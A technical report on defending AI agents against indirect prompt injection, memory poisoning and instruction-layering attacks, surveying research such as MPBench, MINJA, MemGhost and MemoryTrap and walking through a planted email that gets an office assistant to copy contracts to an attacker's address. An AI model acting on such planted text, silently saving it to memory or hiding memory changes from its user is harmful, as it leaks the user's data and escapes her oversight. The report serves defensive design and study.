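# Isolating an AI agent's execution environment and context against memory poisoning and instruction-layering attacks

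## How an agent's context is assembled and what can be isolated

Anthropic's September 2025 engineering post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A program runs a large language model (LLM) repeatedly, letting it call tools, read the results and act again. People use agents to write code, browse the web and handle email, and much of the text agents read in doing so comes from strangers. Someone who writes an email or web page that an agent later reads can plant instructions in it, and the agent may carry them out with whatever access its user has given it. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the planted text can end up in them and take effect weeks later.

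Isolation is one defense against these attacks. It keeps the agent's code away from files and networks it does not need, and keeps text from untrusted sources out of places where it can do harm. How far this is possible depends on how the agent's input is assembled.

The example here is an invented office assistant. It reads its user's email, keeps a memory file about her and her work, runs small scripts (such as one that turns an attached spreadsheet into a chart) and sends messages in her name.

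### The agent loop

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the office assistant's would work in much the same way. The user might ask the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and note any new meetings. The harness combines her request with its standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read the inbox". The model cannot open the inbox itself, so the harness opens it, appends the emails to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

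An agent's context is the text the model receives at each query. Bolin explains that every query in Codex is stateless, so the harness must resend the history each time, and the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which makes caching efficient. An email that the assistant opens at step three is therefore still in the context at step forty. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on agent memory management, lists this persistence among the features that make planted instructions dangerous in agents.

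Each model has a maximum context length. When a session nears it, the harness performs compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary, and in the 2025 design the agent continued from that summary and the five files it had opened most recently. The model therefore selects what to keep from a context that contains both the user's text and text from third parties.

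### Long-term memory

Compaction only extends a single session, whereas long-term memory is text that the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) article *Agent memory* lists conversation history, repository instructions, searchable documents and saved workflow states among the things people call "memory". The office assistant's long-term memory is the simplest kind, a text file that the harness loads when a session starts.

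*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or their surroundings, such as a dislike of meetings before ten. Experience memory records what the agent did on past tasks and how it turned out. Procedural memory holds reusable steps, such as those for assembling the monthly newsletter. It is the most damaging place for an attacker to write because the agent loads and follows those steps directly.

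They also formally model a memory system as a triple (S, W, R). S is the store, W is a write function that maps the context to an update of the store, and R is a retrieval function that maps a query to a subset of the stored entries. Poisoned content can enter through W because the context includes every email the assistant has opened that session. R then returns entries without checking where they came from.

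### The instruction layers

An instruction layer is one source of instructions in the context, and a typical agent has several. Codex's context begins with a system message, tool definitions and model-specific instructions. Codex then adds a message describing the sandbox (the enforced limits on what the agent's code can reach), optional developer instructions, the user's standing instructions, and a note on the current folder and shell. The user's new request comes last. These inputs include AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions kept with the code (InfoQ, 2026). Claude Code has a similar stack. Anthropic's documentation lists an organisation-wide file, the user's own file, a project file shared with colleagues, a private local file, extra rule files, and notes that the agent writes for itself.

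For the office assistant the layers look like this.

| Layer | Who writes it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | Role, general rules, safety limits |
| Tool descriptions | The developer or an outside supplier | What each tool does and when to use it |
| Shared instruction files | The employer or colleagues | House style, approval rules |
| Long-term memory | The agent, in earlier sessions | Facts, past tasks, procedures |
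| User's request | The user | Today's task |
| Earlier output | The model, in this session | Reasoning, tool calls, summaries |
| Tool results | Anyone whose content a tool fetches | Email bodies, attachments, web pages |

Tool results, in the bottom row of the table, are data and should inform the agent, not instruct it. The table includes them because an email can contain instructions as easily as a system prompt can. Memory is harder to classify because the agent wrote it, which makes it look like the agent's own knowledge, but any line in it may have come from a stranger's email.

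Developers rank the layers in an instruction hierarchy. Codex, for example, gives each item a role that shows its weight, from system at the top through developer and user to assistant. The ranking influences the model but does not guarantee that it complies. Claude Code concatenates its instruction files, so a later file does not override an earlier one, and Anthropic describes the result as "context, not enforced configuration". If a user's rule conflicts with a project's rule, Claude may follow either, even when both rules are legitimate and there is no attack.

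### One sequence of tokens

The Codex harness holds each layer as a separate item with a type, a role and a content field. The server then combines the items into a single prompt and converts it into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the result as one continuous sequence in which only special markers distinguish system instructions from user requests and tool outputs. The model processes a planted command through the same attention mechanism as a genuine one.

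Engineers have solved this problem before, in telephone networks and databases. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that a 1980s standard fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine cannot interpret the typed text as an instruction.

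Language models have no such cure so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that there may never be a complete one, because a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Marking off the data and training the model to give it less weight can both help, but they overlay the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

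*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal states to measure how weak the markers are. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise from the model's internal state which tag was in force. Because the text was always the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's openly available models. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

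The model's representation of the text therefore depended on the wording and hardly at all on the tag. This result comes from one conversation in one fairly small model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others, and it also appears in behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured least confusion to 70% where they measured most. There is also some evidence that the link is causal. When the researchers reworded forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

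### The attacks and the attacker

Indirect prompt injection exploits this missing line. The attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, to make the agent follow them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) characterizes the attack as external text gaining influence over the agent although its source has no authority to direct it.

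The emphasis on authority is right, because the presence of an instruction is weak evidence of a successful attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats a command in outside data as necessary for an attack but not sufficient. Suppose a user has asked an assistant to handle a colleague's routine requests, and the colleague emails "please send me the third-quarter figures". The assistant should act on that email, but a stranger could send the same sentence without the user's authorisation. A filter that looks only at the text cannot distinguish the two emails, because the text does not show whether the action serves something the user authorised.

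Memory poisoning means getting attacker-chosen content into an agent's long-term memory so that it influences later sessions. According to Dash and colleagues, the attacker must trigger a write, control what the agent writes, and have the agent retrieve the entry later in a way that changes its behavior. An ordinary injection has to be in the context every time the attacker wants it to work, whereas a poisoned memory needs one successful write, through any of several routes called write channels.

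"Instruction-layering attack" has no settled definition. Related terms include Cloud Security Alliance's *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, which covers covert payloads that work through memory stores and retrieval systems across several sessions. In this report, an instruction-layering attack is one that either makes text from a low-authority layer pass for text from a higher one or spreads an instruction over several layers. An example of the first is an email body written to read like the user's own request. An example of the second is an innocuous definition in a shared document that turns harmful only when a later email relies on it. Instruction layering overlaps with injection and memory poisoning. For example, an email that passes for the user's request and has the assistant save a false note is all three.

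The attacker throughout is an outsider who can write content that the agent will read. Dash and colleagues assume the attacker cannot read or modify the agent's memory, alter its system prompt, send messages as the user or see the model's reasoning, and does not know which model is running. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, assume a similar attacker, and tools and services that are not malicious but may carry other people's comments and emails. However, they assume the attacker knows the format in which the agent receives its data, because they argue that an attacker can recover it. Malicious employees, stolen accounts and hostile tool suppliers are stronger threats that need separate defences.

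### Two boundaries

A designer can isolate an agent at two boundaries. The execution boundary limits what a hijacked agent can do: which files its scripts can open, which addresses they can contact, and which tools it may call and with whose credentials. The context boundary controls what text enters the context of the model that chooses the actions, which limits what text can hijack the agent.

An execution boundary is firm when software outside the model enforces it. In Claude Code, for example, instruction files shape the agent's behaviour, but the client program enforces the settings, including a list of forbidden actions, regardless of the model's output. David C recommends that designers concentrate on deterministic safeguards like these, because an attacker who steers the model effectively has direct access to its tools.

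But an execution boundary is not enough on its own. The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, according to Bolin, and tools that the user adds from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Even if the office assistant's scripts ran in a perfect sandbox, with one folder and no network, a planted instruction could still get it to forward a contract to an outside address. It would do this with its message tool, which has to reach the outside world. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* warns that sandboxing gives no protection against abuse of the tools and credentials that the agent needs for its work. Narrower permissions help, and ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of five countries, criticises write access to every inbox as excessive. However, the assistant still needs permission to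 send some messages.

A context boundary on its own fails differently, because it can block planted instructions and still let false data through. Choi and colleagues studied attacks that disguise false data as something the agent has reason to trust, such as the name of a comment's author. The agent then continues the user's task with bad information. Against state-of-the-art agent defences, planted instructions succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of attempts, while planted data succeeded in 50.0% in the worst case. In one demonstration, a comment on a software project falsely appeared to come from a maintainer, and coding agents ran the malicious commands in it. Choi and colleagues conclude that the context boundary must separate trusted from untrusted data as well as instructions from data. They are probably right, but until someone builds that reliably, the damage has to be contained by limiting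 what the commands can reach.

David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The office assistant would lose its right to send messages as soon as it opened a stranger's email. Long-term memory makes this rule much harder to follow. Suppose the assistant reads the email on Monday, without sending rights, and saves a line from it to memory. On Thursday, with its full rights restored, it loads the memory file, which now contains that line among the user's preferences. Dash and colleagues observe that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

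## Mapping the ways into an agent's memory

Most agents have several routes by which a stranger's text can be written to memory and later appear among the user's preferences. A designer who thinks only of the obvious route, a command to remember something, will guard only that one. Dash and colleagues found four such write channels in current agents, which they distinguish by what starts the write and what decides its content.

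| Write channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Attack classes that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text telling the agent to save something | That text | Explicit command insertion, conditional command insertion |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any content the agent meets during a task | The model's reading of the policy | Policy-conformant fact injection, false precedent insertion |
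| Compaction | A full context, or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary | Salience-driven compaction poisoning |
| Finished task turned into a procedure | The course of the task, such as a new workflow or a recovery from an error | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | Skill-procedure insertion |

With an explicit instruction, the agent stores what it is told to store without adding its own judgement. If the user asks the assistant to remember that she is away in August, it saves that, and it may also save something if an email contains a similar request. In the other three channels, the model infers what is worth keeping. A standing policy, such as an order to save anything relevant, makes every email a candidate for memory even if nobody asks the agent to save it. Compaction becomes a write channel when the harness stores the summary for later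 sessions. In the procedure channel, the agent notices that it may need to repeat a task it has just done and writes up the steps as a "skill". If the user asks for the write-up, Dash and colleagues count it as an explicit instruction, because her request started the write.

### Listing the routes for a particular agent

A reviewer can start at the memory store and work backwards. For each piece of code that can change the store, the reviewer notes what triggers it, what determines the content, and whose text may be in the context when it runs.

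The dedicated memory function is only one way into an agent's memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps its lasting state in a folder of text files that the agent can edit. These files hold remembered facts, daily notes, the user's profile, a description of the agent's role and its standing instructions. Any tool that can edit them is a route into memory. A line from an email that ends up in the instructions file also moves up several instruction layers at once.

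OpenClaw's agent can edit its memory files during scheduled runs that nobody is watching, just as it can in a conversation. A scheduler starts the agent at intervals to check the inbox, and the agent notifies the user only if it finds something that meets a condition the user has set.

Add-on memory systems introduce additional writes to an agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) connected an agent to five open-source memory systems. After every session, its software gave the memory system a record of the request, the tool calls, everything the tools returned and the final answer. The agent doesn't have to decide to remember an email it reads, because the record already includes it. Of the four channels, compaction is the most similar to this process, since the end of the session triggers the write.

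### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues attribute the channels' exposure to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data or identify the source of a passage. The first exposes the explicit channel, and the second exposes standing policies and compaction.

Two more weaknesses are in the prompts. A policy of saving "relevant or important" information has no clear limit, so a false statement qualifies if it looks relevant. Compaction prompts also typically include no instruction to separate trusted from untrusted text. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) found that a forged user message passed into the summary as genuine in 87–100% of attempts with five coding harnesses and in none with four others. The difference depended on how the harness passed the history to the model.

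The remaining five weaknesses are in the system's design. Typically, nothing checks an entry between the decision to write it and its storage, and all sources share one context. These two weaknesses expose every channel except procedures. An attacker can also trigger compaction by sending enough text to fill the context while the planted content is still in it. The last two weaknesses affect procedures. Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent saves it, and an agent that refines its procedures treats any step that ran without error as validated. Later steps may depend on a planted step, which makes it harder to remove.

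A designer can do little about the model, but the prompts and the harness account for seven of the nine.

### Strong and weak signals

The six attack classes differ in how easily someone inspecting the text could spot them. Strong-signal attacks contain wording that a filter could pick out, such as "remember" or "from now on", while weak-signal attacks read like ordinary content.

Explicit command insertion is the simplest strong-signal attack. A web page or email contains an instruction for the agent to save something to memory. Conditional command insertion delays the write until the user says "yes" or "sure". The agent summarises a document and asks the user a question, and the answer triggers a write without the user's knowledge. Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats one claim at least three times in different words, because a summarising model treats repetition as a sign of importance.

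Policy-conformant fact injection gives a filter little to detect. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a network guide states that re-entering a password at a certain address is standard procedure. The sentence does not give the agent an order, and it would be harmless if the address were genuine. To catch it, a filter would have to check the address against the one the company really uses. In false precedent insertion, the attacker supplies a fabricated record of a past task, with its steps and successful outcome, which the agent stores as experience and imitates. In skill-procedure insertion, the agent carries out a task with one planted step and then saves the whole sequence as a procedure.

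Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors, and all four missed more of the weak-signal attacks than of the strong-signal ones. But these labels fit some classes of attack only loosely. They label compaction poisoning strong-signal, but some of their templates blend the repeated claim into the natural prose of each section. A reviewer should therefore judge an attack by its wording rather than rely on its class.

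### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often these attacks work. It has 3,240 attack cases, with 240 for skill-procedure insertion and 600 for each of the other classes. Another 2,997 harmless cases test for false alarms. In each attack case, the agent receives an ordinary task, such as one involving email, a calendar or files, and the task material contains one planted passage. After the session, a separate language model checks whether the memory store contains the attacker's directive, word for word or paraphrased. A new session then opens with a question on a related subject, and the researchers check whether the agent's response reflects the planted entry.

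It makes sense to count paraphrases because the attacker's influence can carry over into a later session even if the original wording does not survive, as *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out.

MPBench yields two rates:

- Attack success rate = poisoned writes ÷ attempts
- Retrieval success rate = poisoned writes that change later behaviour ÷ poisoned writes

"Attack success" here means only that the agent stored the poisoned content. The retrieval rate covers only those cases, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that change later behaviour. For explicit commands on OpenClaw, that share is about 8% (18.25% × 44.23%). For conditional commands on HERMES, a Nous Research agent that also writes its own procedures, it is about 70% (76.00% × 92.76%).

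All results in the table are percentages. Each end-to-end figure is the product of the two published rates, and the end-to-end averages are averages of those products. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, with default settings.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: retrieved | OpenClaw: end to end | HERMES: written | HERMES: retrieved | HERMES: end to end |
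|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| False precedent | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
| Skill procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |
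| Average | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

The write rate alone can be a misleading measure of danger. On OpenClaw, conditional commands have nearly four times the write rate of explicit ones, but their end-to-end success rates are similar, at about 9% and 8%.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap between the agents to HERMES writing to memory more readily. Its retention policy is more permissive, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, about a page of text, which an attacker can easily reach. The difference matters most when the signal is weak and the model has to infer that something is worth saving. Plausible false facts got into memory in 64.50% of cases on HERMES and 8.33% on OpenClaw.

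The other reason for the gap is how each agent loads its memory. HERMES puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always in the context, in the layer with the most authority. OpenClaw retrieves stored entries only when it calls a search tool. Skill-procedure insertion, which OpenClaw does not support, explains none of the gap, since without it HERMES would average 68.33% for writes and 65.30% for retrieval.

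Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test them separately. The agents differ in many ways, and Dash and colleagues did not vary the write policy or the loading method on its own.

They acknowledge that they tested only one model and that others may behave differently. They also acknowledge that, for email, Slack and web browsing, they placed the planted passage beside the user's request in a block labelled as untrusted external data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool as it would in real use. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how an email assistant would fare. The follow-up question was also always related to the planted entry, whereas a real user might not raise the subject for months.

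### Changing only the memory system

Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of memory because they kept the same model and changed only the memory system. In their main experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked through 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They planted one passage in one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary work.

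Four of the five systems stored the passage in some form in at least about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, uses a language model to extract facts from each session and stored the passage in 61%. Retrieval varied more. A-MEM, which searches stored session notes, returned the planted content in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti, which returns facts about relations between things, did so in 33%. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the passage word for word but left it out of the facts it returned. The agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 46% of runs with A-MEM and 25% with Graphiti. Those figures rose to 71% and 30% after Yang and colleagues had another model revise the passage over several rounds of trials.

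These rankings change with the conditions. With the revised passages, a system called Letta had the highest share of affected tasks. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues first filled each memory with about fifty harmless conversations and mixed the task domains. The passage then had no later effect in Letta, but the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs with Memora. Testing an agent with an empty memory may therefore reveal little about how the same agent will behave after a year of use.

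Yang and colleagues also found that planted content spread within the memory of all five systems. When the agent acts on a poisoned entry, the record of that session is saved to memory as a second poisoned entry. This happened even though they excluded retrieved memories from what they wrote back. The reviewer's map therefore needs an arrow from memory back to itself.

### From database access to a single email

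Early attacks required much more access. *AgentPoison* (2024) optimised a trigger phrase so that queries containing it fall into one compact region of the embedding space, the numerical map an agent uses to find similar texts. The planted records sit in the same region, so the agent retrieves them. But the attacker must first put those records directly into the memory or knowledge base.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement with an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. In a medical example, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a false note that A's data is now under patient B. The agent stores the question along with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the note each time, until the stored question looks normal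 and only the reasoning is false. When someone else asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records as worked examples and looks up patient B. Averaged over three kinds of agent, the attack got its records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the false reasoning in 76.8%.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) regards such attackers as impractical because they would need the user's credentials to reach the memory or the agent. This objection is fair for the office assistant, which serves one person, but weaker for a helpdesk agent whose memory a whole company shares. *MemPoison* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that earlier attacks fail against memory systems that select what they store.

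MemGhost, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, needs neither credentials nor a shared memory. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The researchers trained a small language model to write such emails, using an imitation of a personal agent as the target. The model earned a higher reward when the false memory ended up in a file that loads in every session, and when the agent's reply to the user did not reveal the change to its memory.

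They tested the result on 56 cases held out of training. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, revealed nothing to the user and then acted on the memory in a new session. When the agent checked mail in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% on an assistant built with the Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked for the mail check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Handwritten commands to save something silently never led either model to write to memory, so both evidently resist crude commands, but this gave little protection against the trained emails.

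OpenClaw's 87.5% is hard to reconcile with its average of about 5% in MPBench. The models differed, and MemGhost's emails came from long training. Where the memory is written may also matter. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw loads its core memory files every time and only the daily notes depend on retrieval, whereas Dash and colleagues describe all retrieval as going through the search tool. The two accounts would be consistent if most of MPBench's poisoned entries landed in the daily notes, but neither paper settles this. Zhang and colleagues also started with 200 candidate cases, inserted each false memory by hand and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour, which favours the attack at the last step.

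When the user's request also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, the attack's success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. But OpenClaw still made the poisoned write in 67.9% of cases. The user could now notice it, but she would still have to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. In a background run, the user isn't there to ask for a report.

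The study assumes the email has already reached the inbox, so its rates don't account for spam filtering. It covers plain text and single users, and does not follow memories over weeks of use. The preprint's limitations section contains placeholder text, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution until a finished version appears.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies already use a mild form of memory poisoning as advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, among them health and finance.

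These attacks usually used a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opens the reader's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Freely available software generates these buttons.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants stored the message or acted on it later. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour from earlier reports. The findings show that businesses have a motive and the tools to make such attempts.

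These links also give attackers another way into the agent's memory. Dash and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot send messages as the user, but a prefilled prompt arrives as a user message, so a rule that only the user may write to memory would not stop it. The designer has to treat text from a link as coming from whoever wrote the link, even though it appears in the user's input box.

### One email through two sessions

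Suppose the office assistant has none of the defences that later sections describe, and its system prompt tells it to save useful facts about the user's work.

On Monday the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One email comes from a stranger posing as a supplier. Most of it is about a delivery date, but in one sentence the stranger mentions, as if it were common knowledge, that the user's office sends copies of signed contracts to a certain archive address.

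The assistant summarises the delivery date and then follows its standing policy. The remark about contracts looks like a fact about how her office works, so the assistant writes in the memory file that copies of signed contracts go to the archive address. It does not record who made the claim. The user reads an accurate summary and closes the session, which removes the email from the context.

On Thursday the harness loads the memory file, and the user asks the assistant to send a signed contract to a client. The assistant sends the contract and CCs the archive address. The client receives the contract and the user sees a finished task, so neither has reason to look further. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent turned an imported note into a default rule and later named the wrong recipient in an expense summary it had otherwise completed as asked. A filter that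 scanned Thursday's context would find a line in the assistant's own words instead of the email.

The assistant may now record how it sent the contract, or save the steps, including the archive copy, as a procedure. The attacker's address would then be in memory twice, and the second entry would come from a task that the user requested and that appeared to go well. If she later found and deleted Monday's line, the assistant could still go on copying contracts to the attacker.

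## Ranking the instruction layers and testing the ranking

The archive address attack worked on Thursday because the assistant gave a line from its memory file the same weight as the user's own wishes. An instruction hierarchy should prevent this by ranking a stranger's remark too low to count as an order. The harness assigns each piece of text a rank, and the model has to obey the ranking. An attacker can exploit a failure in either.

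### Assigning authority

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models rank instructions in the descending order system, developer, user and tool. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI's published rules give tool outputs no authority by default, and describes Anthropic's ranking for Claude as similar but explicitly not strict.

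An agent has more layers than that, so the developer must decide where each one ranks. A sensible principle is that a layer should rank no higher than the least trusted person who can write to it. The office assistant's memory file then belongs near the bottom, because text from a stranger's email can end up in it. The full ranking might look like this:

| Layer | Rank | May decide | May not decide |
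|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | The assistant's role and safety limits | Anything the model's maker forbids |
| Shared instruction files | Developer | House style, approval rules | Exceptions to the safety limits |
| User's request | User | The task, the recipients, whose emails to act on | Exceptions to the employer's rules |
| Tool descriptions from outside suppliers | None | How to call that tool | When to call other tools, where data goes |
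| Long-term memory | None | Facts and habits that help with a task | Permissions, new recipients, standing orders |
| Earlier output | None | The plan so far | Whether the user has approved something |
| Tool results | None | Facts for the task | Any action |

The user can give some authority to a lower layer, for example by asking the assistant to handle a colleague's routine requests. The colleague's email is still a tool result, and the assistant may act on it only to the extent the user authorized.

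A file's name does not reliably indicate its rank. He and colleagues inspected six coding harnesses and found that the project file AGENTS.md has user rank in Codex but ranks above the user in Kimi and OpenCode. Skills have two ranks, since their descriptions load at system level and their bodies arrive as user messages. He and colleagues determined these ranks from captured requests, session histories and source code, and a reviewer should do the same.

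### One conflict among four layers

Guo and colleagues express the ranking as a procedure that starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the roles from the top down. Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i's instructions allow.

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

In other words, a lower instruction counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher one. Suppose the office assistant's context contains these four instructions:

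- The system prompt forbids sending passwords by email.
- The employer's file, at developer rank, requires a copy to the records office of every contract that leaves the company.
- The user asks the assistant to send a signed contract to the client and copy nobody.
- A stranger's email states that copies of signed contracts also go to an archive address.

The system rule removes every response that mails a password, and the employer's rule removes those that send the contract without a copy to records. The user's request to send the contract and copy nobody then conflicts with the employer's rule. Read literally, the procedure treats all of a role's instructions as one set, so it would discard her whole request and the contract would never be sent. It makes more sense to take the instructions one at a time, as *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) does in its own formal version of the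 procedure. The assistant would then send the contract with a copy to records, and it should tell her that it did not follow her instruction to copy nobody.

Once "copy nobody" is gone, nothing in the higher layers forbids a copy to the archive address, so an agent following the procedure would obey the stranger's line in the email. Putting tool results last is therefore not enough, because the agent still obeys them whenever the higher layers don't cover the action. The table prevents this by giving tool results no authority at all. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* does so by defining a conflict to include any action outside the scope that higher-ranked parties have authorised. Either way, the contract should go only to the client and the records office.

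### Promotion

Instruction-layering attacks take three forms: promotion, imitation and splitting. Promotion loads low-authority text into a higher layer. If the assistant had saved the stranger's line on Monday and the harness loaded memory into the system prompt, the line's request for an archive copy would have become part of the procedure at the highest layer, and a model that followed the ranking perfectly would have sent the copy.

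Claude Code once had this weakness. Researchers at Cisco found that it loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, and they used this to build an attack called MemoryTrap. The user asks the agent to set up a downloaded project, the agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. An installation script then rewrites the memory files of every project. It also changes the global settings for hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically and whose output can enter the context.

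The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a set phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice. When asked where to keep an API key, the agent recommended writing it into a source file shared with the rest of the project and gave no warning.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls this the right fix for the path Cisco found, but its author worked on the Cisco research, so it is not independent confirmation. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine and any script that runs under their account, so users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

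This position is defensible because MemoryTrap needs the attacker's code to run on the victim's computer. That is far more access than an outsider who can only send text has, and such code could do plenty of damage without touching the agent's memory. But the lesson about rank holds however the text got into memory, and MemGhost showed that a single email can put it there. HERMES still loaded its memory into the system prompt when Dash and colleagues tested it. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, recommends isolating high-trust places such as the system prompt from data that users control.

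Promotion can also happen without a memory file. When an agent passes part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context, the harness presents that job as a user message, even if its wording came from a file the first agent had just read. Stored goals and scheduled tasks can also come back as user messages. In tests by He and colleagues where the agents could act without review, the models followed the ranks they could see. Most attacks failed when the text stayed at tool rank, but promotion achieved all 13 harmful objectives on all six harnesses.

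If the harness raises the rank of a piece of text when it builds a new context, better training cannot fix the error, because the model never receives the original rank. A reviewer can look for these promotions by listing every step where the harness builds a new context and comparing each piece of text's rank before and after. Any rise that the user did not approve is a fault in the harness.

### Imitation

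In imitation, the text stays in its low layer but reads as if it came from a higher one. The attack exploits the weak markers described earlier. Ye and colleagues found the same weakness in tool markers. Even inside them, text written like a user's message scored only 9% to 20% as tool output, depending on the model. Simply stating that the following text comes from the user can also mislead a model.

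Newer models seem to resist the known versions of this attack. In an agent test by Ye and colleagues, which used only OpenAI models of the GPT-5 generation or earlier, forged reasoning succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts. He and colleagues tried forged reasoning and forged message markers on their six harnesses, with up to ten attempts per method. Neither method achieved any of the 13 objectives on five of the harnesses. On the sixth, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, forged reasoning achieved four objectives and forged markers achieved three.

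Both the tasks and the models differed, so these numbers do not measure a trend. He and colleagues also took the methods from earlier papers, so the newer models may only be recognising familiar tricks rather than where text comes from.

### Splitting and logic-layer injection

Splitting spreads an instruction over several parts that look harmless alone. A stranger might mention in an email that "the usual copy" of a contract goes to the archive address, and the assistant saves this as a fact about the office. A week later the user asks it to send a contract "with the usual copy". Because the user gives the order and the stranger supplied only the address, there is no conflict between layers for a ranking to resolve. The table's rule against taking new recipients from memory would stop this case, but only if the assistant notices that the address came from memory. None of the benchmarks below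 tests splitting.

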